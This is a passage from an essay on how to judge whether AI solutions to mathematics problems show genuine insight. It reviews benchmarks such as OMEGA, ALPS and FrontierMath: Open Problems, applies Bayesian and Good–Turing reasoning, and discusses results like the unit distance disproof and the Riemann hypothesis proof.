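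In the *transformative* tests, the method the model has practised fails or becomes impractically long. A model might practise on cubic equations that it can solve by listing the fractions that could be roots and trying each one. The test then asks it to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which no fraction satisfies. Substituting x = t − 2/t cancels most of the terms and leaves t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, so x is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, or about 0.196.

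For each test, Sun and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems. They mainly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a version specialised for mathematics showed the same pattern.

The exploratory results were good but uneven. On logic puzzles, where the model had started at 30%, training added 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and 53 at a higher one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. In some cases, training did not help at the higher difficulty. For example, training on greatest common divisors up to the fourth level of difficulty left the score on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

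The model was much worse at combining methods. Practice raised its score on one type of geometry problem from 13% to above 80%, but its scores on problems that needed two practised skills together usually rose by only a few points. Its score did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

On the transformative problems, the trained model mostly scored near zero. Its score on one type rose by ten points, but it was still using the old method and had succeeded on variants easy enough for that method to work. On another type, about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model had solved 70% of the unusual problems, and training on the standard ones lowered its score by 30 points.

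That last result is the most interesting because it shows that narrow practice can make a model keep using a method when it is the wrong one. It doesn't show that RL can't lead to new strategies, because a thousand problems of one or two types is very little training and doesn't reward the model for using its other methods. A student who had done only cubic equations for a month might also choose the wrong method.

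The model was small and is now old. The best current systems can clearly combine methods from distant fields, as OpenAI's did when it used towers of number fields to place points in a plane. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025 without extra training, and the models' accuracy fell towards zero as the problems got harder. Those results provide little evidence about today's models.

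OMEGA also controls only what a model practises during RL, not what it read before. One transformative problem asks how many words of length n you can make from n − 1 copies each of three letters. There are 3ⁿ ways to choose the letters, and the only impossible words are the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. The model solved the practice problems case by case, so counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is new relative to them, but the method is in any textbook on the subject. A high score on these tests would show that a model can abandon a practised method when it stops working, which is a real part of mathematical skill, but the new method could be one it had read about many times.

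### Asking for a different solution

OMEGA grades final answers, so it reveals a new strategy only indirectly. The 2024 CreativeMath study asked for novelty directly. It took 400 problems from eight levels of competition, ranging from American middle-school contests to the IMO, showed a model some known solutions to each problem, and asked for a different one.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) reused those problems in *CLAWS* to test five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been trained with RL for mathematics. Two larger language models judged the results. A solution counted as creative if both judges rated it correct and at least one rated it different enough from the solutions in the prompt. On the main test set, 6% to 15% of the answers counted as creative, and 42% to 67% were wrong. Kim and colleagues mainly studied whether one could predict the verdict from which parts of the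 prompt a model attends to while writing.

A solution can count as "different" without being an insight, as the paper's example prompt shows. The problem is to find the largest power of 2 that divides 13⁴ − 11⁴, and both known solutions factorise the expression as a difference of squares. A different and quite neat method is to write 13 as 12 + 1 and 11 as 12 − 1 and multiply out. Most terms cancel, leaving 8 × 12³ + 8 × 12, which is 32 × 435, so the answer is 32.

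The main test also showed the models at most two known solutions per problem, so a third solution that every contest trainer knows could count as creative. Under the judges' guidelines, a solution could also count as creative merely for being much longer or much shorter. A high score would show that a model has several methods available and can avoid the obvious one on request. To show that the model had thought of a new method, someone would have to search for earlier uses of it.

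Models can also be tested on posing new problems. In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had one copy of a GPT-5 model propose problems in differential geometry and another criticise them, repeating this until the critic accepted them. This produced 665 problems. One concerns exotic spheres, which are shapes that can be stretched into an ordinary sphere but not smoothly. The problem is whether an exotic sphere can be distinguished from an ordinary one by the collection of all the ways to give it non-negative curvature.

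Chen and Jiang say that people checked the problems and found many of them unknown to experts and worth studying, but they don't give the numbers needed to work out a proportion. They also concede that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, which is a very high bar, since hardly any problems posed by humans resemble it either. Unlike a proof, a question can't be marked right or wrong when it first appears, because its quality also depends on what people later make of it.

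### Infinite structures to order

In August 2026, *ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) introduced a test that uses no human or AI judge. Its problems were meant to have answers a computer can check, to be ones no model can have seen before, and to each need a structure made specially for it.

Xie and colleagues used sets with a single operation, written ⋄, which turns any two elements into a third. A *law* is an equation that has to hold for every choice of elements. For example, addition of numbers satisfies x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. A set with only one element satisfies every law, so the question is whether a larger set can satisfy a given law. A computer can often answer this by trying larger and larger finite sets. They kept only laws for which they had a proof that no finite set with more than one element would satisfy the law. Each of these laws either forces all elements to be equal or is satisfied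 by a larger set that has to be infinite. Laws of the second type are called *Austin laws*.

They exist because a function on an infinite set can send every element to a different place and still not reach every element. For example, adding 1 to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never gives the same result twice, but it never gives 0. On a finite set, a function that never sends two elements to the same place must reach every element. Each law in ALPS guarantees a function that never sends two elements to the same place, and if that function also reaches every element, the law forces the set to have only one element.

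Nobody can write out an infinite table, so the solver submits a short list of equations that describes the structure. An automatic theorem prover checks that the list is strong enough to imply the law, but not so strong that no set with at least two elements satisfies it.

One of the laws has the form x = y ⋄ (x ⋄ (M ⋄ y)), where M stands for a longer expression. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed two equations:

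y ⋄ (x ⋄ y) = x
x ⋄ (z ⋄ y) = x ⋄ y

The second equation lets you delete M from the law, which leaves y ⋄ (x ⋄ y). By the first equation, this equals x, so the law follows. But for any element t, the first equation also gives t = y ⋄ (t ⋄ y), and the second turns the right-hand side into y ⋄ y. Every element therefore equals y ⋄ y, so the set has only one element after all.

Xie and colleagues gave 4,141 laws to eight configurations of leading theorem provers. Within 30 seconds per configuration, the provers settled 2.2% of the laws. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled another 0.6%, all by proving that the law forces all elements to be equal. Xie and colleagues conclude from this that the obstacle is the lack of a method rather than of computing power.

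This conclusion is too strong. The 4,141 laws were the ones that provers had already failed to settle while Xie and colleagues were preparing the test. Provers settled about 46% of all 7,483 laws that the team certified as suitable. Ten minutes is also a short time in this field, where the prover EQP needed eight days to prove the Robbins conjecture. And for the 262 Austin laws that the team identified during preparation, provers built the infinite structure in a median of 0.1 seconds. So building one does not always take creativity, though it may for the remaining laws.

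The test covered three OpenAI language models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all long superseded. The easy part had 63 laws that force all elements to be equal, and a simple search can settle each one in under five seconds. With three tries per law and feedback after each try, o3 proved six. It proved nine, or 14%, when the prompt included some useful intermediate results, but a second run reproduced only one of those nine. The other two models proved none.

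The hard part was a sample of 25 laws that no prover had settled, and none of the models settled any of them. In 23 cases, o3's last proposal was too strong, like the one from o4-mini above.

The score of zero on the hard laws is difficult to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 25 have an infinite structure to find. The poor scores on the easy laws are more informative. They mostly show that these models could not apply an unfamiliar rule accurately several times in a row. Later models are far more reliable at this, so their scores could be very different, and the generator can produce new laws to test them on.

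A high score from a current model on the hard laws would be good evidence that it had produced correct structures that it could not have memorised and that standard provers had missed. The model might have found them by writing a program to try thousands of lists of equations, so Xie and colleagues limit their claim to the problem and the answer, leaving out the process. A system might also find one method that settles most of the laws. ALPS would then no longer test tailored construction, but the method could be a better piece of mathematics than any number of separate solutions.

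### Choosing the open problems in advance

At the other extreme, FrontierMath: Open Problems uses research questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced the first 14. The mathematicians who contributed them used a four-tier scale to rate how much a solution would matter.

| Tier | An example from the launch |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | For any given n, construct a network showing that a certain Ramsey number is above 4n − 2 |
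| Solid result | Build a family of surfaces of a certain type, in a number system where 1 + 1 + 1 = 0, with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose group, in Galois's sense, is the exceptional group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot comes undone if you pass the string through itself once |

The contributors estimated that between 2 and 100 mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem. They also guessed how long the best-qualified person would need for an even chance of solving it, with answers ranging from a week to ten years. Many said these guesses might be no better than noise.

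A program has to be able to check every solution. For M₂₃, testing a polynomial is quick, even though no known method, including large computer searches, had found one that works. If a problem calls for a construction that works for every whole number, the solver submits an algorithm, and the checker runs it on numbers for which nobody had a construction.

This requirement biases the selection. Epoch AI says that the problems tend to be concrete and may not need theory building. At launch it also left out counterexamples to conjectures that most mathematicians believe, because failing to find something that probably doesn't exist proves nothing. This rule is sensible, but it would have excluded the unit distance problem, on which AI later produced one of its best results.

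The first attempts, by GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, went badly. The models could usually solve easier variants with known answers. On the unsolved problems, they tried to find an answer by optimisation where a conceptual approach was probably necessary, or recognised that the problem was open and stopped. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems, so these attempts are only a baseline.

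Epoch AI also listed in advance what would make a solution less impressive, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later. A person might have supplied the conceptual part, or an overlooked paper might already contain most of the solution. A company might use a month of supercomputer time on a search, or the checker might accept an answer that misses the point of the problem. But Epoch AI would not think less of a solution for adapting known results in new ways, because much of mathematical research does the same.

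The list's main advantage is that it was fixed before the results came in, so anyone can count the failures as well as the successes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (as of July 2026) gives this as one of the project's main purposes. A high score, particularly in the upper two tiers, would show that AI can regularly solve problems that mathematicians had picked out as important, and that the famous cases were not lucky exceptions.

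In July, Epoch AI thought that even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. It plans to look for new theory in the solutions to its problems rather than guess beforehand which problems need it. This is more honest than declaring in advance that a problem can't be solved without new mathematics, as many people did with the Riemann hypothesis, but the required form of the answers will sometimes make new theory hard to detect. A solution to the M₂₃ problem, for example, is just a list of 24 whole numbers. Like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, it could be completely convincing without showing how it was found, unless the system's working is also published.

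## How far should one update when an AI's solution is missing from the experts' list?

When nobody has published a system's working, experts often compare its solution with the ones they already know. If the solution isn't on their list, it is tempting to conclude that the system had an idea none of them had. But there are at least three other explanations:

- The system wrote a grind-out proof, which the experts left off because nobody would want to read it.
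- It retrieved a method from work that the experts hadn't come across.
- The list is incomplete, and the solution is an ordinary one that nobody had written down.

How much the absence tells us depends on how often each of these would produce a missing solution.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

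The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose you think a grind-out proof is 14 times as likely as an insight, so the odds on insight are 1 to 14. You then learn something that is 40 times as probable if the system had an insight as if it ground out the proof. Multiplying the odds by 40 gives 40 to 14, or nearly 3 to 1 in favour of insight.

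If the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if the evidence is very surprising.

### Burnham's argument about the solution guide

Before the 2025 IMO, Burnham considered in an essay for Epoch AI what it would mean if AlphaProof found a solution missing from the graders' guide. He thought such a solution would probably be uninteresting, as AlphaProof's long case analysis had been the year before, because the organisers try to find every approach to a problem and take particular care to rule out unintended shortcuts. He accepted, though, that a system might find an insightful solution that people had missed.

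An AI solution's absence from a thorough guide is evidence against insight, because the guide's omissions aren't random. The organisers look hard for short, clever solutions and have little reason to write out a tedious one, so a tedious solution is more likely to be missing than a clever one.

The argument fails if the experts did not search thoroughly or all searched in the same direction. The specialists on primitive sets had all begun with the same sequence of moves, so any list they compiled would have lacked the short route that GPT-5.4 Pro found. The argument is also much weaker once somebody has read the proof and found it short, because a short proof is unlikely to be a brute-force one. And organisers may leave out a trick from a niche journal because they don't expect any contestant to know it, in which case its absence from the list suggests that the AI retrieved it.

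### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has solved a hard olympiad problem, and we have already ruled out the possibility that its solution is an ordinary one the organisers forgot to list. Before looking at any other evidence, we give insight a probability of 5%, a grind-out proof 70% and retrieval 25%. We then learn three things in turn.

| Evidence | Probability if insight | Probability if grind-out | Probability if retrieval | Chance of insight afterwards |
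|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solution is missing from the guide | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Experts find a short, reusable idea in it | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 14% |
| A search finds no earlier source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 32% |

The first result comes from multiplying each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation. This gives 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 for insight, 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 for a grind-out proof and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for retrieval. The total is 0.795, so the probability of insight is now 0.015 ÷ 0.795, or about 2%. It started at 5%, so the solution's absence from the guide has made insight less likely, as Burnham argues.

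When the experts find a short, reusable idea, the probability of a grind-out proof falls from 79% to 15%. Most of that probability moves to retrieval, which rises to 71%, because a retrieved proof can contain someone else's excellent idea. The search then makes retrieval much less likely, and the three explanations end up nearly equal, at 32%, 33% and 35%.

Even after experts have found an idea in a proof, there is still a serious possibility that it is a grind-out proof. Such proofs were so common to begin with that even a 2% chance of experts reading an idea into one matters.

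The least certain number is probably 0.2, the chance that a search misses an existing earlier source. Raising it to 0.5 would lower the final chance of insight from 32% to 21%, and lowering it to 0.02 would raise the final chance to 46%. Kolda traced the published technique behind two AI solutions to her problem only because the solutions resembled each other, so 0.2 may be too low.

Another reason to raise it is that multiplying the probabilities assumes the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, and they may not be. A source obscure enough for the organisers to miss is probably hard for the searchers to find too, especially if they are the same people. The failed search then partly repeats what we had already learned from the guide.

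The starting probabilities matter at least as much. Someone who started with a 20% probability of insight, and reduced the other two probabilities in proportion, would end at about 69%. So two careful people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the system had an insight.

### Estimating what the list lacks

The example didn't account for ordinary solutions that the experts failed to list. We can estimate how common these are with a method that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during wartime codebreaking.

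Suppose 40 contestants solve a problem. Twenty-two use one approach, ten use another, four use a third, and the remaining four each use an approach nobody else does. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next solver's approach will be new is the share of solvers whose approach appeared only once, here 4 out of 40, or 10%.

This is because exactly four of the 40 contestants used an approach that none of the other 39 used. So if you had collected 39 of the solutions and were waiting for the last, its approach would have been new about a tenth of the time.

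The estimate is rough when there are few solvers. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that in the worst case its average squared error is about 0.608/n, where n is the number of solvers. The typical error is therefore up to about 12 percentage points with 40 solvers, which is more than the estimate itself, and up to about 2.5 points with 1,000. Only five contestants fully solved problem 6 in 2024, so the method would be nearly useless there. Someone would also have to count the approaches in the contestants' scripts, because a guide that describes each approach once doesn't record how many people used it.

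More seriously, the method assumes that the solvers are independent draws from a single population. Contestants who share a coach aren't independent, and an AI system doesn't belong to the population of contestants. When Li and colleagues had models prove Euclid's propositions again, the AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled the human ones. The 10% is therefore the chance that the next contestant will do something new, and the chance for a model could be very different.

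*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) grouped human solutions by approach and checked whether correct LLM solutions fitted any of the groups. On average 24% did not, ranging from 14% to 32% across models. The paper also found that 31% of the human solutions matched no LLM solution.

A solution's absence from the experts' list is only limited evidence that it involved an insight. Suppose 1% of a model's correct solutions involve an insight and about 25% are missing from the list. Even if every solution with an insight is missing, they make up only about 4% of the missing solutions. About 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's number theory solutions matched no human group, which lowers that figure to about 2%.

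The study also found that the unmatched solutions often used obscure techniques from the literature in number theory, and calculations with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers in geometry. These methods are close to the retrieval and grind-out explanations, and they support Burnham's suspicion that a solution missing from the experts' list is usually nothing special. The researchers warn that the results aren't evidence of new mathematics, because their list of human solutions is incomplete.

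Ye, Gu and colleagues (2025) drew a bolder conclusion from shorter lists. In their CreativeMath study, *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, they described a correct solution that differed from all the listed human ones as "a truly original contribution." They took their lists from a website where competitors post solutions, and thought the lists were nearly complete. But the 400 problems they tested had 605 listed solutions in total, about 1.5 per problem.

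Ye and colleagues also found that correct answers to harder problems were more likely to count as new, and suggested that tough problems encourage creativity. But their olympiad problems tended to have fewer listed solutions than the medium-difficulty ones, so a model could have been equally inventive on both and still looked more original on the olympiad problems.

The Good–Turing method may be more useful for studying a model's own solutions, because repeated runs of one model are independent draws from one source. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related formula to estimate how many theorems LLMs could state but have not yet stated, based on how many came up once, twice and so on. One could also have an older model solve a problem 1,000 times and count the approaches that appear only once. If there were three, the chance of a new approach on the next attempt would be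 about 0.3%. If a newer model then regularly used an approach that never appeared in those 1,000 attempts, the older model probably would not have produced it in a few more.

### Gowers's evening

In May 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Gowers that a model had settled the unit distance problem. Gowers mistakenly thought it had proved Erdős's conjecture. In his contribution to the *Remarks* by Alon and colleagues, he recalls spending that evening adjusting his view of the world, since it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he was very relieved to learn that the model had instead disproved the conjecture.

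In either case, AI had solved a famous problem with no human help. But Gowers could imagine a system that still lacked some essential mathematical ability finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He found it harder to imagine such a system finding a proof. The conjecture had remained unsolved even after Guth and Katz brought powerful new tools to a closely related problem, so a proof seemed to need another major idea.

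Suppose, for illustration, that a system capable of deep insight had a 10% chance of finding a proof, and a system that was only persistent had a 0.1% chance. A proof would then have a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of deep insight. If their chances of finding a counterexample were 10% and 5%, the ratio for a counterexample would be 2. Someone who had thought it 5% likely that the system was capable of deep insight would raise that to 84% on hearing that it had found a proof, then lower it to about 10% on learning that it had found a counterexample instead.

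Gowers had believed the conjecture was very probably true, so the disproof was the more surprising result mathematically, but he learned less about the AI from it.

Bloom reacted similarly. He says that a proof would have been "truly incredible", and that he was a little less surprised when he heard that the result was a counterexample. He was less surprised still when he saw that the construction was, with hindsight, a natural generalisation of Erdős's own.

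That last step needs more caution than the one before it. Many good ideas look natural once you understand them, so this one would probably look natural whether or not it took insight to find. What people did beforehand is better evidence. Tsimerman, for example, decided to give up on number fields of growing size. Gowers himself was betting that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to "explain away as easier than expected with hindsight."

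By his reasoning, August's zeta result and November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count for more than a counterexample would, because both are proofs. But he also assumed that such a proof would need a major new idea, and it is still in question whether the Riemann hypothesis needed one.

### Counting the failures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions, costing less than $2,000 each, to ten problems on which nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

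Suppose one system solves 5% of such problems because it has good ideas, and another solves 0.5% because it occasionally gets lucky. If we choose one problem beforehand and the system we are testing solves it, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of good ideas. But if we see only ten published successes, the better system probably needed about 200 problems to produce them and the lucky one about 2,000. Without knowing how many problems were tried, we can't tell which system we are looking at. The same question applies to OpenAI's much larger October release.

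Companies can also choose which tests to announce. Burnham noted before the 2025 IMO that Google might reveal AlphaProof's results only if they were impressive. He wasn't sure how to allow for this, and said his forecasts were about the best system of that kind Google had, whether or not it published the results. They were probably too low as predictions of what Google would announce.

Selection of this kind affects what we should expect from the system's next attempt. It has much less effect on how we should judge a proof we can read, because the proof contains the same idea even if the system failed on 1,999 other problems. Human mathematicians also publish their successes and keep quiet about most of their failures.

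A solution to a problem that somebody named in advance is better evidence. On 16 April 2026, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to answer people who had decided that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. The list included the unit distance problem. He thought AI would eventually make progress on at least a couple of them, but didn't expect it within a month.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. thezvi quotes him as saying that people could reasonably ask whether earlier successes were just the famous problems that happened to be easier for AI. They can't dismiss this one that way, because it was the problem people most often named beforehand as a warning sign. That seems right, and it makes the Riemann proof stronger evidence than a surprise success on one of a long list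 of problems would be.

Forecasts are open to the same kind of selection, because if enough people post predictions, some will get the date right. In July 2026 somebody posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November, the same day the Lean organisations confirmed the proof. In the same story, AI overturns Gödel's theorem the following February.

### Deciding afterwards what would have counted

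If we estimate the likelihoods after seeing the result, we can get whatever ratio we like. A sceptic can decide that a system without insight would easily have solved the problem, and an enthusiast can decide that no such system could have. We can avoid this by writing down beforehand what we expect to see under each hypothesis.

Bets are one way to do this. In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to work on its own to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected to lose. He had slowly changed his forecast over the previous year, and said so three months before AI disproved the unit distance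 conjecture.

Without the bet, he could have protected his original view by deciding that the papers were less impressive than he had imagined. He can still do that with the bet, since he judges the papers' quality, but it would be much more obvious.

Burnham, who had also set out his expectations beforehand, concluded for Epoch AI that he had learned little from the 2025 olympiad. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, because a system would probably have solved the same five problems with or without a new ability.

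A result can show that the test was bad, so changing the criterion afterwards is sometimes right. But whoever changes it should explain what was wrong with the old test and be willing to apply the new one to people.

### The solution, the model and AI in general

The Riemann proof justified a large update about whether the theorem was true, leaving almost no doubt, but a much smaller one about whether the argument contains an insight. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all." Later readers may find the answer in it, which is a reason to postpone judgement about the solution.

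We can update our view of the system now, because we already know that Alpöge and Claude produced a correct proof. But they worked together, and an expert who chooses a promising direction makes success more likely, so the proof is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone.

Traders on prediction markets updated sharply on what AI would do next, raising their estimate of the chance that anyone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to above 50% in a week. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Going from 5% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 19, meaning the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as probable in a world where somebody is about to settle P versus NP as in a world where nobody is. thezvi calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks 5% was too low, which would make part of the jump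 a correction of an earlier mistake.

He says he barely changed his own mind, because earlier advances in mathematics had already persuaded him. This can be consistent. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. Since they were going to get that news at some point, he said, they should feel that way immediately and not act surprised later.

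The argument is sound as long as one allows for the chance that the news won't come soon. Suppose you think some claim about AI is 20% likely. You also think there is a 10% chance of a proof within the next year, which would raise your estimate to 50%. Then a year without a proof has to lower your estimate to about 17%, so that the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%. If you would raise your estimate after a success but never lower it after a failure, your present estimate is too low.

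### From mathematics to everything else

In 2025, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, the AI theorist Cole Wyeth claimed that LLMs had "made precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He took this as a sign that they were not capable of original research. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample.

Demski recounted a rumour about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it. The chemist assumed that the idea must be somewhere online, but couldn't find it even knowing the details. Demski drew only a weak conclusion from the story.

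He also cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris. So an LLM can work out a fact that isn't in any single training example, although Demski admits that the setup was artificial and people already knew the answer.

The absence of something is evidence only to the extent that we would have expected to see it. If LLMs capable of an occasional insight had an even chance of going unrecognised until early 2025, the lack of a known example should only have halved the odds that they were capable. One commenter suggested that people might miss such insights because, when a person and an LLM develop an idea together, people tend to give the person all the credit. If they go on doing so until the LLM can do everything alone, its ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

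Wyeth said that an AI proof of any open mathematical conjecture would change his mind, provided that nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. His standard was "conceptual knowledge production." AI has since proved many such conjectures, but people still disagree about whether it has produced new concepts.

He had already begun to change his mind in late 2025, when he wrote that his argument was not holding up very well and that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go, even though he still knew of no very convincing original insight from an LLM. He later lost a bet about the pace of progress, and now thinks AI will more likely than not overtake people very soon. The lack of insights was a poor predictor of how fast AI would improve at other things.

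Yudkowsky makes the opposite inference, from a mathematical success to a general danger. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making better AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That is below weapons grade, but the same process might soon reach it.

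Understanding AI also raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. We might then have AI that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

The proof is poor evidence for choosing between these views. AI systems can check their mathematics in Lean, so we would expect them to do well there even if their skills went no further. The views are also closer than they sound, because Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover wedding plans, which nobody can definitely test before the wedding. The important disagreement is whether AI research is enough like mathematics for the same methods to work.

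In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected all the public data it could find on how fast people and AI were making discoveries. METR's *Q* (2026) reports that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that of mathematical results somewhat, but that the discovery of optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, are often easy to test, so being able to test an answer does not seem to be enough for rapid progress, at least not in every field at the same time.

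METR calls these very loose observations, and they predate the autumn's results. They also cover only public discoveries, and AI companies may well be making others they haven't disclosed.
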